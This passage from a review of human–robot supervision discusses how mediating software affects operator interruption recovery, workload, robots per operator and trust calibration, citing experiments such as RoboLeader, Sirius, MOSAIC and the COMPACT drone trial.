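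DORO's cameras sit on a mount that can turn. In a typical manual driving mistake, operators drove off after an interrupted scan, forgot that the mount was still turned and hit something. With the monitoring software on, DORO suggested resetting the mount.

Finzi and Orlandini ran ten tests in each of three modes, in practice arenas of three sizes.

| Average per test (20, 30 and 40 m² arenas) | Bumps | Victims found, out of 4 | Share of time the operator was active |
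| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual driving | 11, 7, 9 | 3.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 100% |
| Operator and software | 3, 2, 2 | 2.5, 2.6, 2.1 | 10–15% |
| Robot alone | 2, 1, 2 | 1.3, 1.4, 1.2 | 0% |

The operator and software together had far fewer bumps than the operator alone. But the robot had just as few by itself, so most of the improvement probably came from letting it drive rather than from better recovery after the operator's interventions. When an operator steps in very often, DORO's planner has to replan so frequently that it can only check the operator's choices for consistency and warn about safety problems.

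### Which preparations to reverse

A mediator may have changed both the machinery and the robot's permissions to let a person work. NASA's software did this before maintenance jobs at the water-recovery plant. When the engineer finished, the software had to determine which changes to reverse.

With one job at a time, it can reverse them all. The difficulty starts when jobs overlap. The plant's locks mostly prevented this, but Martin and colleagues ran into the problem when they began planning an override that would let an engineer go ahead despite a refusal. They developed preliminary algorithms to separate the changes that the software can undo from those that another authorized job still needs. The paper does not spell them out, but the basic rule can be written as:

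Undo(k) = C_k − (all settings that any other active job needs)

C_k is the set of changes the software made for job k. Suppose Ana is replacing the membranes in the reverse-osmosis unit when Ben overrides a refusal and starts calibrating the bioreactor's pressure sensors.

| Setting | Does Ana's job need it? | Does Ben's job need it? | What the rule does when Ana finishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
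| Reverse-osmosis unit shut down | Yes | No | Restarts the unit |
| Units downstream of it on standby | Yes | No | Restarts the units |
| Bioreactor on standby | Yes | Yes | Leaves it on standby |
| Bioreactor disconnected from the units downstream | No | Yes | Leaves it disconnected |

The rule protects Ben's calibration, but it also restarts the reverse-osmosis unit, which gets its water from the bioreactor. With the bioreactor disconnected, the unit's pumps would be drawing from a blocked source, which can damage them. The software therefore has to check whether the resulting combination of settings is safe, as well as compare lists of settings.

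The software can also restore the wrong settings when Ben finishes. The bioreactor was already on standby when he started, so returning the plant to its condition at that point would leave the bioreactor on standby indefinitely. The software needs to store the settings from before the first of the overlapping jobs. Even those may be out of date if a tank has filled up during a full day's work.

The order of steps also matters. After a tube cleaning, if the software switches automatic shutdowns back on before the pressure has settled, the bioreactor may shut down at once.

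A robot's permissions raise the same problem. If the mediator has closed the pump hall to the inspection robot because two crews are working there, it should not reopen the hall when the first crew leaves. Counting the crews inside would handle that case, but it would not be enough if one crew had left a ladder across the robot's path.

### Getting the operator back up to speed

Operators also have to resume their work after an interruption. An operator may return from a phone call to find six robots in new places, or turn back to one robot after driving another for ten minutes. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* distinguishes static tasks, such as writing, which stay unchanged during an interruption, from dynamic ones, such as air traffic control, which keep changing. Supervising robots is a dynamic task, so operators must remember where things stood and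 also find out what has changed.

The resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the return to the task. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) describes earlier research in which people resumed sooner if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, or if a marker showed where they had left off. A mediator could give the operator a few seconds' notice before a non-urgent request and mark the robot they were dealing with.

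The worst outcome is that the person never resumes the interrupted task. Sasangohar (2009), in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, gives the example of a Northwest airliner whose crew did not finish their preflight checklist after a call from air traffic control. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

A replay can show operators what they missed, but it takes time to watch. St. John and colleagues found earlier that a written list of events helped people resume more effectively than a video replay, which typically slowed them down. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried to combine the two. Their display marked each event with an icon on a timeline, and clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. Another version could also play a stretch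 of time at about ten times normal speed.

Nine students each supervised four simulated drones and left the room six times, for about two minutes each time. When they returned, some situations had only one sensible response, while in others the best response depended on what had happened while they were away. For example, a dangerous area might have appeared on a drone's route and be drifting south. Passing it on either side would solve the immediate problem, but only someone who knew about the drift would have a reason to choose the northern route, which was better.

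Later experiments put one person in charge of a whole drone team protecting a convoy. That person's timeline covered four kinds of event: attacks on the convoy, lost drones, strikes scheduled too late to protect it, and changes in the communication links.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Time to recover | Quality of recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott and colleagues, 2006 | 9 | No help, clickable events or animated replay | No significant difference | Noticed 90% of events with help and 75% without |
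| Scott and colleagues, 2008 | 12 | With or without a timeline | No significant difference | No significant difference in decisions |
| Sasangohar, first study | 24 | With and without a timeline | 9.8 seconds with it, 28.0 without | Significantly better decisions with it |
| Sasangohar, second study | 14 | Timeline on a separate tablet or on the main map | No significant difference overall | No significant difference in decisions |

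The 2006 results are weak evidence for replay. The study split just nine people into three groups, and the difference in events noticed was only a trend. The paper calls the improvement in simple decisions significant at a lenient threshold of 0.1, but the p-value was 0.102. How people used the display is more informative. Those with the animated version seemed to take longer over complex situations, probably because they had to watch the time between events. Several found the timeline cluttered. They looked mainly at threats and targets, which affected their mission, and used the icons for routine drone changes mostly to fill in a report for the experimenters.

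In the 2008 study, the timeline may have slowed recovery from interruptions. Participants with military training took about 25 seconds longer to recover with it than without it, although that comparison involved only six people. Few participants used the timeline as intended, and only two clicked on an event. Most relied on their memory of the map, sometimes also checking the messages that had arrived while they were away. This was workable because the interruptions lasted only one minute.

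Sasangohar changed the conditions that had let participants rely on memory. The interruptions lasted two minutes, participants had to search a world map for a hidden location, and the missions were harder. Participants also had to pass a basic competence test before the experiment began. All 24 worked both with and without the timeline, and all used it when it was available. The timeline cut their recovery time by almost two thirds.

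This is good evidence that a summary of events can help, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. The designers had built the timeline around the events most relevant to the commander's decisions. A plant operator will sometimes return to an event that nobody thought to include, and a quick look at the timeline could then be misleading. Half of the participants also used the timeline during the mission and not just after interruptions, so it may have helped partly by keeping them better informed beforehand. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, also report faster and more accurate recovery with a timeline, but this is probably the same experiment and should not count as a replication.

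Moving the timeline from the tablet to the main map did not make people faster on average, though most said they preferred it there. The map version seemed to help with complex decisions but slow people down on simple ones. Sasangohar suggests that people facing an obvious decision felt less rushed and spent the extra time gathering information.

This suggests that the mediator should give the operator a short list of changes that affect their next decision, with details available on request. If the robot had finished three gauges and found a blocked corridor while the operator was away, the corridor should come first. Oberacker and colleagues similarly propose an automatically managed queue for an operator with several robots, so that the operator does not have to work out which open task is most relevant.

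### Choosing a new task instead of resuming the old one

MOSAIC, the system that Oberacker and colleagues tested in a Swiss quarry, largely avoids having to return a robot to an exact point in a task. It divides the mission into objectives, each with a place and a type, such as measuring a particular rock. Each robot's main loop checks whether the operator is driving. If not, the robot scores the open objectives by how well it can do them, how far away they are and how much battery they would use. It claims the highest-scoring one, attempts it and records the result. If the attempt fails, the robot releases the objective, and any suitable robot can then claim it.

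Under this loop, a robot that comes out of manual control chooses its next objective based on its current position and its teammates' plans. It needs no record of a half-finished movement, but it may not return to its earlier task. If the operator has driven it across the quarry, for example, another objective may now be closer. An operator who wants the original task finished can assign it to the robot directly.

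MOSAIC pauses robots partway through an objective when they need human judgement. When a robot reaches a rock or a patch of ground it is supposed to measure, it suspends its mission-level autonomy, so it stops choosing its own objectives, and sends a picture to a scientist. The scientist picks the exact spot, the operator adjusts the target position for the arm, and the robot takes the measurement. Resuming is comparatively easy here because the robot has requested one specific piece of information, and neither it nor the rock is likely to have moved.

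Even a simple record of progress can be wrong. The software for Husky, a wheeled robot, logged 80.8% of the mission as planning time, although the robot was taking measurements during much of it. Oberacker and colleagues suspect that the software never received confirmation that Husky had claimed its objectives. In the quarry, this mainly distorted the statistics. A mediator that relied on that log to resume work after an interruption might have repeated a finished measurement or assigned Husky's current one to another robot.

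### Handing control back to a learned policy

Robots that learn their movements from examples often have no explicit list of steps to return to. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe a system called Sirius, in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over whenever it seems about to fail. At each moment, the team's behaviour is:

π(s) = I_H(s) π_H(s) + (1 − I_H(s)) π_R(s)

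Here, s is the current situation, π_H is the person's behaviour, and π_R is the robot's learned policy. I_H is 1 while the person is intervening and 0 otherwise. When the person lets go, I_H drops to 0 and the policy takes over from wherever the arm is. The formula has no separate step for checking what has changed.

Letting the robot resume from what its cameras show works well when they show everything that matters. If the person has moved a gear a few centimetres, the robot can see its new position. It is riskier when two stages of a task look alike. In one experiment, the robot opened a drawer, put a coffee pod inside and closed the drawer. If a person took over, finished the job and handed back control, the robot would see a closed drawer, as it did at the start, and might open it again. The network that Liu and colleagues used has some memory of recent steps, but it may not be enough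 to tell the two situations apart. A mediator could prevent the mistake by recording that the pod was already in the drawer and ending the task.

Sirius reduces the problem by learning from the person's corrections. Each new round of training gives the corrections half the total weight, although they make up a small part of the data. It gives no weight to the 15 or so robot actions just before each takeover, because people needed about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already going wrong. The policy therefore trains more on the kinds of situations in which people hand back control. Over three rounds, people had to intervene less and less. But only one person supervised each task, so the results may depend on that person's skill and caution.

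The person and robot together completed every task, but some handovers may still have failed, because the person could take over again if the robot resumed badly. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Oberacker and colleagues give an average retry ratio of 19.4% for MOSAIC's two measuring robots, but they do not separate attempts that followed human control from the rest. The closest figures come from tests by Zhang and colleagues in which a user changed a robot's task partway through. The learned policies did much better if they first retraced their movements, but those robots were starting a new task rather than returning to an old one.

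Measuring failed resumptions directly would not be difficult. Sirius already labels every step with who was in control, so researchers could use its logs to count how often a person took over again within, say, ten seconds of handing back control.

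## What mediation does to the operator's workload

A mediator removes some of the operator's work and adds some. It can answer routine requests, keep track of suspended tasks and list what changed while the operator was busy. But the operator then has to read the list, check the mediator's decisions and sometimes correct them. The operator's total workload may rise or fall, and a lighter load does not always produce better work.

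### Measuring workload

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) lists three kinds of workload measure, all of which have weaknesses: ratings, performance on a second task, and physiological signals.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | The operator scores the work on a questionnaire, usually afterwards | Short peaks of demand, and differences in what people consider demanding |
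| Second task | The operator does sums or puzzles as well, and slower answers suggest less spare attention | How the operator chose to divide their attention; the second task also adds work |
| Physiology | Sensors track the heart, eyes or brain | The cause of a change, since excitement or exertion can also raise the heart rate |

Most of the studies below use the NASA Task Load Index. People rate the mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration of a task, and how well they think they did. In the version the US Army used, they also compare the six items in pairs and choose the one that mattered more. Six items make 15 pairs, so the overall score is:

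(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Here r is the rating of an item and w is the number of times the person chose it. Two people who give identical ratings can therefore have different scores.

A low workload score can also have a bad cause. An operator who trusts the mediator's summaries and no longer looks at the robots will probably report a low workload. Workload scores therefore mean little without a record of how well the operator and robots performed.

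### How many robots one person can run

Neglect time is the average time an operator can ignore a robot before its expected performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what to do and give the instructions. Olsen and Goodrich used the two to estimate how many similar robots one person can run, a number known as the fan-out:

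fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 is the robot that the operator is dealing with at the moment. The others have to manage alone until their turn.

Suppose an inspection robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. A mediator that answers the robot's routine questions extends the 60 seconds to 90, but the operator then spends an extra 10 seconds per interaction checking the mediator's decisions.

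| | Without a mediator | With a mediator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglect time | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Interaction time | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Robots per operator | 60/20 + 1 = 4 | 90/30 + 1 = 4 |

The mediator does not let the operator handle more robots, because it lengthens both times by half. The operator could handle a fifth robot only if the check took 2.5 seconds or less. The operator is also equally busy with or without the mediator, since four robots leave no free time. The one difference is that the operator switches robots 120 times an hour with the mediator and 180 times without it, which may be less tiring.

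The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that robots need help one after another. When two need it at once, one has to wait. A later version of the formula adds the average waiting time to the interaction time. If robots in the example wait 10 seconds on average, the number one operator can handle without a mediator falls from four to three. In the Swiss quarry, four working robots took up 78.2% of the operator's time. At the same rate, a fifth robot would have brought that to about 98%.

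Crandall and Cummings compared such formulas with what people could do. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to carry objects out of a maze in eight minutes. For each object, the person also had to find a city on a map, a stand-in for examining a camera picture. Results improved up to about six robots and then levelled off. The teams of six and eight reached deeper into the maze than the teams of two but collected only about three more objects, and they left more robots behind when time ran out. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at four to six.

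None of the formulas consistently predicted that number. The basic formula gave higher estimates when the measurements came from larger teams, because neglect time depended on the operator as well as the robot. People with two robots had time to spare and kept correcting routes that looked odd, whereas people with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. The formula that included waiting times gave more consistent estimates, but they were too low. A designer who tests a mediator with one or two robots may therefore misjudge how many robots an operator could run with its help.

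### The RoboLeader experiments

RoboLeader, the US Army Research Laboratory's route-planning agent, was an adviser, so its results are only indirect evidence about mediators.

*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) reports the first experiment, which divided 30 people into a group with the agent and a group without it. Everyone searched simulated streets for 10 armed insurgents and 10 bombs, once with four robots and once with eight. Six times per mission, an obstacle or a piece of intelligence made a robot's route unusable. People without the agent had to notice this and draw a new route, while the others received one from RoboLeader. Both groups had to find the targets themselves in the robots' video.

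| Average per mission | Four robots, no agent | Four robots, RoboLeader | Eight robots, no agent | Eight robots, RoboLeader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets found, out of 20 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| Score on five situation-awareness questions | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Workload score | 67.4 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 67.1 |

Missions took 20.68 minutes with RoboLeader and 23.77 without it, a significant reduction of about 13%. The two groups did not differ significantly in workload or in the total number of targets found, but the RoboLeader group found about 18% more targets per minute.

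Adding robots had a larger effect than adding the agent, RoboLeader. With eight robots rather than four, people found significantly fewer targets, understood the situation less well and reported more workload. Those who ran eight robots with RoboLeader rated the work about as demanding as those who ran four without it, but they found fewer targets. An organisation that installed such an agent and then doubled the number of robots per operator could see search performance fall while workload scores stayed the same.

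The agent may have reduced workload by more or less than the scores suggest. Women rated their workload 14 to 19 points higher than men did, while the RoboLeader group and the other group differed by only 5 points. With so few people in each group, a slight difference in the proportion of women could hide a real effect or create the appearance of one. The RoboLeader group enlarged the robots' video pictures significantly less often. Chen and colleagues interpret this as complacency, although people who enlarged more pictures did not find significantly more targets.

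The next experiment avoided unequal groups by having each person try every condition. In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011) asked 28 people to use four ground robots to corner a truck moving at about 3 miles per hour, while also watching the robots' video for insurgents. A drone showed the truck's position on a map.

| Condition | Who planned the robots' movements | People who cornered the truck |
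| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | The person set every point on each route | 63% |
| Semi-autonomous | The person chose destinations and RoboLeader found the routes | 96% |
| Semi-autonomous with bar graphs | As above, with a display of how well the robots were closing in | 86% |
| Fully automated | RoboLeader proposed destinations and routes, which the person could change | 86% |

Workload averaged 63.87 in the manual condition and 58.36 across the three RoboLeader conditions. The difference was significant when the researchers combined the RoboLeader conditions, but not when they compared all four conditions separately. RoboLeader did not significantly affect the search for insurgents either, and people found 61–64% of them in every condition. Having operators choose destinations instead of drawing routes seems to have helped most, since full automation did not raise the success rate further,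 though it did produce the best scores for how well the robots surrounded the truck.

In *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments* (2013), Chen, Quinn and colleagues placed the operator in a vehicle. Each person managed the routes of that vehicle, a drone and a ground robot while watching for threats nearby. This time, workload was significantly higher under manual control than with RoboLeader, and people detected fewer targets. The difference from 2010 may come from the added task of watching the vehicle's surroundings. In the earlier experiment, the targets appeared in the robots' own video, so a faster mission also left less video to search. In 2013, operators could use any attention that RoboLeader freed to look for threats around the vehicle.

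It is less clear who gains most from such help. In the 2010 study, people with higher spatial ability, tested with rotated cubes and questions about direction, found more targets whether or not they had the agent. The agent also seemed to help them more in finding bombs, but the difference was not significant. In the 2011 study, spatial ability made no difference to performance, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the truck was too slow for it to matter. Frequent video gamers did corner the truck more often than others in the manual condition (70% against 43%). *Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013), which probably describes the same experiment as the other 2013 paper, reports the reverse of the 2010 trend. Situation awareness improved with the agent's autonomy only among people with lower spatial ability. These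 findings are too inconsistent to justify giving an operator more or less help on the basis of a spatial test.

### Showing the operator where to look

An operator who no longer has to steer can attend to something else, and may then miss that the robot has stopped. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving sums. They sometimes steered it directly and sometimes laid out a path for it to follow. They noticed significantly later that the robot had stopped when it had been following a path. This difference disappeared when the interface added a beep and a flashing icon.

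Stopped robots also attract less attention. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people watching recordings of two robots at work. Participants looked at precise gripper work more often than its share of the time would predict, and at driving or idle robots less often. They had to talk aloud to the robots to stay engaged, which may have affected where they looked. Still, a plant operator could easily spend too long watching one robot turn a valve while another sits stuck in a corridor, so a mediator should announce the stuck robot.

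Announcing every problem at once leaves the operator to decide which to handle first. A mediator could decide instead, using methods from the study of queues. If three robots need 10, 30 and 90 seconds of the operator's time, they wait an average of 70 seconds for their turn when the operator works from the longest job to the shortest, but only about 17 seconds in the reverse order.

A group at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh tested whether people work well when software directs them. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) summarises two experiments in which operators searched for disaster victims with a team of robots and repaired robots that failed. In the first, all faults took equally long to repair, so the order of repair should not have mattered. Yet operators did better with a panel that showed every failed robot than with a queue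 that presented one at a time in order of arrival. Both groups did better than operators with no alerts.

The faults in the second experiment ranged from quick to fix, such as a robot stuck against an obstacle, to slow to fix, such as a map display that had stopped updating. The experiment also added a queue that put the shortest job first.

| Display | Where it did well | Where it did poorly |
| --- | --- | --- |
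| All faults at once | Repairing robots quickly | Missed victims, workload |
| One fault at a time, in order of arrival | Missed victims, workload | Repairing robots quickly |
| One fault at a time, shortest first | Repairing robots quickly, workload | No measure |

In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), the shortest-first queue fell between the other two for missed victims and matched the better of them on everything else. It gave people most of the benefit of choosing for themselves without the work. Queueing theory had predicted that robots would be repaired faster with this queue than with the open panel, but they were not, even though people with the panel did not choose the shortest jobs first. They may have picked repairs that fitted in with what they were already doing.

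A mediator can put short jobs first only if it can tell how long each will take, so the robots have to diagnose their own faults. The rule also takes no account of importance, so if short jobs keep arriving, a robot whose fault takes a long time to fix may never reach the front of the queue, even if it is blocking a fire exit.

### Advice on what to do next

An agent can also weigh the benefit of each job against the time it takes. *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) describes such an agent, built for search and rescue and for warehouse work. Operators still dealt with the robots directly, but the agent filtered the robots' requests and suggested one action at a time, which the operator could ignore.

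Finding the best sequence of actions for a whole mission would take far too much computation. The agent therefore looks only a few actions ahead. In the simplest case, with one action, a certain outcome and no discount for later rewards, the value of an action is:

V = C × R_during + (T − C) × R_after

C is how long the action takes, T is the time left, and the two R values are the team's rate of useful work during and after the action. Suppose a team of inspection robots reads 4 gauges a minute. The operator could spend two minutes freeing a stuck robot, which would raise the rate to 6, or one minute restarting a camera, which would raise it to 5.

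| Action | Gauges read if 10 minutes remain | Gauges read if 2.5 minutes remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 40 | 10 |
| Free the stuck robot | **56** | 11 |
| Restart the camera | 49 | **11.5** |

The agent would recommend freeing the robot early in the shift and restarting the camera near the end. An operator could do this calculation for two jobs, but could hardly do it for ten while messages keep arriving.

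In trials with more than 150 people and both simulated and physical robots, the agent's advice significantly improved the teams' performance. In the warehouse, advice based on planning further ahead could produce better results than simpler advice, but technically minded operators followed the simple advice significantly more often. Planning further ahead helps little if operators don't see the reason for the advice and do something else.

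Reducing the operator's workload does not always improve the team's performance. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people jointly ran six drones. Automatic task allocation significantly reduced their load but did not always improve overall performance. Three of the researchers have since worked on advice for operators of search-and-rescue drones. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) use the NASA questionnaire alongside their study of operators who must respond to the drones' detection alerts in real time.

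### A planner for jet pilots

Researchers at the German armed forces' university in Munich tested an agent that fits new tasks into a shared plan (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021, *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*). Eight German Air Force pilots used it while flying a simulated fighter and directing several unmanned aircraft. A pilot could give a task to the whole team and let the agent choose the aircraft. The pilot could also name the aircraft, fix the task's place in that aircraft's list, or set an exact start time. The agent worked out whatever the pilot left open and moved any later tasks that depended on the new one.

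On average, pilots handed over a task 0.9 seconds faster with the agent than when they planned by hand. This probably understates the benefit, because the analysis left out every case that took more than 20 seconds, and most of those involved planning by hand. These slow cases occurred mainly when other tasks depended on the new one, so the pilot had to rearrange the plan. Giving a whole job to the team also took 9.5 seconds less than dividing it among the aircraft by hand.

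Pilots made three errors when working by hand and two when working with the agent, too few for a firm conclusion. The errors made by hand took about 180 seconds on average to find and correct, while those made with the agent took about 20 seconds. The agent pointed out conflicts directly.

The experiment did not compare workload ratings with and without the agent, so the time saved on planning does not show that workload fell. No pilot felt overwhelmed in later full missions, but there was no manual version to compare. The agent also had no deliberate faults in these tests. Operators would need to check a planner more if it sometimes made bad choices, and the extra checking would lengthen interaction time, as in the example with four robots.

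Pilots delegated more in complicated situations than for single tasks. For single tasks, they mostly specified both the aircraft and the task's place in that aircraft's task list, although the agent could have decided both. For complicated situations, they gave the job to the team 81% of the time. The agent then distributed 105 tasks, and pilots reassigned only nine, all of which the agent had given to the pilot's own aircraft.

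### Trading workload for unpredictability

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), explain why an operator might not want to delegate everything. Giving the robot only a goal is less work than specifying every step, but the operator is less certain what the robot will do because it can reach the goal in many ways. For example, if the operator asks for readings from five gauges without specifying the order, the robot can take them in 120 different orders.

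Reducing the operator's workload therefore makes a system less predictable, unless the system also becomes more capable. A more capable system can improve one without worsening the other, but the operator still has to choose how much detail to give. Miller and Parasuraman recommend leaving that choice to the operator, who can delegate more when busy and less when the details matter. Making the choice takes some effort each time. Software that adjusts the automation by itself would save that effort but give the operator one more thing to predict.

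According to Heilemann and colleagues, pilots in earlier experiments in Munich assigned a whole mission to up to five unmanned aircraft, which divided it among themselves. The aircraft's high autonomy reduced the pilots' situation awareness and control, and made some pilots complacent. These problems were one reason the later design had several levels of delegation.

More detailed control is not always better either. Goodrich and colleagues asked 30 people to plan routes for three robots that had to reach their targets at the same time or in a set sequence, while minimizing exposure to danger. One display let people change an individual robot's path. The others let them adjust arrival times or the amount of risk, and software worked out the paths. Changing paths led to significantly higher workload and riskier plans, although it was quicker when parts of the map were off limits. A mediator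 can therefore sometimes both reduce workload and improve decisions, if it lets the operator control only the things that matter to the mission.

People also change how they delegate when they have too much to do. In another of the experiments, 23 people guided three robots to a series of goals. Those who had to steer two or three robots by hand in a complicated maze did better than the researchers' model predicted. They had stopped taking each robot to its own goal and instead spread the robots out, sent whichever was nearest, and ignored distant goals. A mediator that treated ignored goals as a sign of overload could have stepped in and disrupted a strategy that was working.

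Some evidence supports letting software make small adjustments while the operator decides the larger ones. Goodrich and colleagues had 11 people hunt three moving opponents with three robots, and interrupted them with a game of Tetris that hid the robots from view. Teams tended to do better when a robot could change its own behaviour, for example by backing away from an obstacle it was stuck against or by following an opponent it happened to meet. But the experiment changed several features at once, and the paper reports only general trends. Goodrich and colleagues also warn that unnecessary changes could cancel the benefit, as false alarms do. In the Birmingham simulation, people rated their workload slightly lower when only the software could switch control, which is a further hint in favour of software.

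Occasionally asking the operator for a decision may not add much to their workload. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people video simulations of a driverless ground vehicle with a drone flying ahead of it. The vehicle either asked the person whether to take over or carried on without asking. The requests made people feel significantly more responsible for the outcome without a matching rise in mental workload. When the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's, people were more likely to take over but did not take significantly longer to decide. But each person had only one ground vehicle to think about, and the same requests from six robots would have to queue for the operator's attention.

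## Trust in the mediator and trust in the robot

A mediator saves effort only if the operator leaves some of its work unchecked. Whether that is wise depends on both the robot and the mediator, which can fail separately. The robot may misread a gauge or misjudge a gap, and the mediator may close the wrong hall or pass on an outdated permission. The operator often sees only the combined result and can blame one for the other's fault.

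Suppose the mediator sets the right limits for 95% of an inspection robot's jobs, and the robot does its part properly in 90%. If their faults are independent and either one spoils a job, 85.5% of jobs go well. An operator who does not know about the mediator will attribute every failure to the robot and think it less reliable than it is, even though the mediator contributed to about a third of the failures.

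Correct behaviour can also look like a fault. Suppose that in 100 trips to the pump hall, the mediator turns the robot back five times because a crew is inside, and the robot breaks down once. If the display gives no reason for the stops, the operator may send a technician all six times, even though the mediator was working correctly in five of them. The operator may also be slow to notice a stop, since participants in a 2026 eye-tracking study by Zhou and colleagues paid little attention to idle robots.

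### Trust that matches reliability

An operator's trust is calibrated when they rely on a system about as much as its reliability justifies. Over-reliance means going along with the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting what it does or proposes when it is right. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort an operator's decisions in much this way:

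| The system's proposal | Operator accepts it | Operator rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Calibrated trust | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Over-reliance | Calibrated trust |

They separately treat the case where an operator correctly rejects a bad route and then chooses another bad one. Here the operator has misjudged the route, not the system.

More trust is therefore not always better. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise when a system reveals more about itself, because an operator who learns that it is unreliable should trust it less. Researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire alone whether an operator's trust matches the system's reliability. They also need a record of when the system was right.

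A mediated robot needs two of these tables, one for the limits and one for the robot's actions. An operator can over-rely on the mediator by accepting a limit that protects the wrong hall, and also under-rely on the robot by driving it manually along a route it could have managed alone.

### The trial in Cardigan Bay

This kind of confusion has happened with a real drone. In a 2017 trial in Cardigan Bay, off the coast of Wales, three military participants tried COMPACT, the policy manager that checks formal preconditions before a drone enters new airspace. The trial had three scenarios, and the participants gave subjective scores.

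One operator did not notice that COMPACT was limiting the drone's autonomy. This operator rated the drone's autonomy low and doubted that it was following policy, although the drone stayed inside its airspace.

The low rating was partly fair, because the drone had less freedom than it could have used. But the operator mistook a limit imposed by the policy manager for a weakness of the drone. Their doubt about policy is more awkward for the designers, because COMPACT was there to keep the drone within policy, and it could not reassure an operator who had not noticed it.

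Such a mistake could lead to the wrong remedy. An organisation might replace a drone that had nothing wrong with it, and the new one would run into the same limits. An operator might take over manually more often than necessary, which would add to their workload and give them little chance to see the drone behave well.

In a second run, a message error did let the drone into unauthorised airspace. Doubts about whether the drone was keeping to policy would have been justified this time, but engineers would not have found the cause in the drone's flying. A precondition protects an airspace only if the information it relies on is correct, so an operator who had come to trust COMPACT completely after the earlier run would have relied on it too much in this one.

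A trial with three participants cannot show how common either problem is. If one of the three misreads a limit as a weakness, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Average scores also mean little, because one unusually strict or generous participant can shift them a lot. But a single clear case shows that the mistake is possible, even for a military participant. This case is clear because the operator's opinion could be checked against where the drone had flown.

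A later exercise collected both kinds of evidence more systematically. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, 2019) lists violations of COMPACT or of the plan among the objective measures, and trust among the subjective ones. Seven experts from Australia, Britain, the United States and Canada took part. In six live trials, they watched an experienced operator run the system and rated it. In seven hour-long simulated trials, with 35 tasks, the experts operated the system themselves. The simulated trials are the better test of an operator's trust because the experts had to depend on the system instead of only watching it.

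### False alarms and misses

An operator who knows which part of the system is at fault also needs to know how that part tends to fail. A mediator that warns about robots in trouble can raise false alarms or miss robots that need help. Even when two mediators are equally reliable overall, an operator may need to double-check warnings from one that often raises false alarms, but watch the robots more closely when using one that often misses problems.

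Suppose a mediator makes 100 checks, and the robot needs help in 50 of them.

| Mediator | Alerts that are correct | Silences that are safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% reliable, false alarms only | 50 of 60 | 40 of 40 |
| 90% reliable, misses only | 40 of 40 | 50 of 60 |
| 60% reliable, false alarms only | 50 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| 60% reliable, misses only | 10 of 10 | 50 of 90 |

If a mediator's only errors are false alarms, the operator should check each alert but can safely ignore robots without one. If its only errors are missed problems, the operator should act on every alert and keep watching the other robots. An operator who has been told only that the mediator is "90% reliable" cannot tell which approach to take.

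In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011), the US Army Research Laboratory asked people to manage four ground robots with help from RoboLeader, its route-planning agent, while doing other military tasks. The laboratory made RoboLeader's recommendations either 60% or 90% reliable, and prone either to false alarms or to misses. The kind of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation, all of which depended on visual scanning. This may be because people keep scanning when they expect the agent to miss things, but stop to check its alerts when they expect false alarms. People with better spatial ability did better at finding targets and editing routes, and how well people controlled their attention affected secondary tasks such as monitoring gauges.

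False alarms are a particular danger for a mediator that can refuse commands. In the earlier hypothetical example, 91% of the mediator's refusals were wrong. An operator who keeps seeing wrong refusals will learn to override them, and if they override every refusal, the harmful commands go through too. A designer can reduce this risk by making the mediator block fewer sound commands, or by giving the operator a way to tell which refusals are correct.

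### Three levels of explanation

Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed a model of what an agent should reveal so that the operator can make such distinctions. They call it the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, and by transparency they mean how well an interface helps the operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Its levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness:

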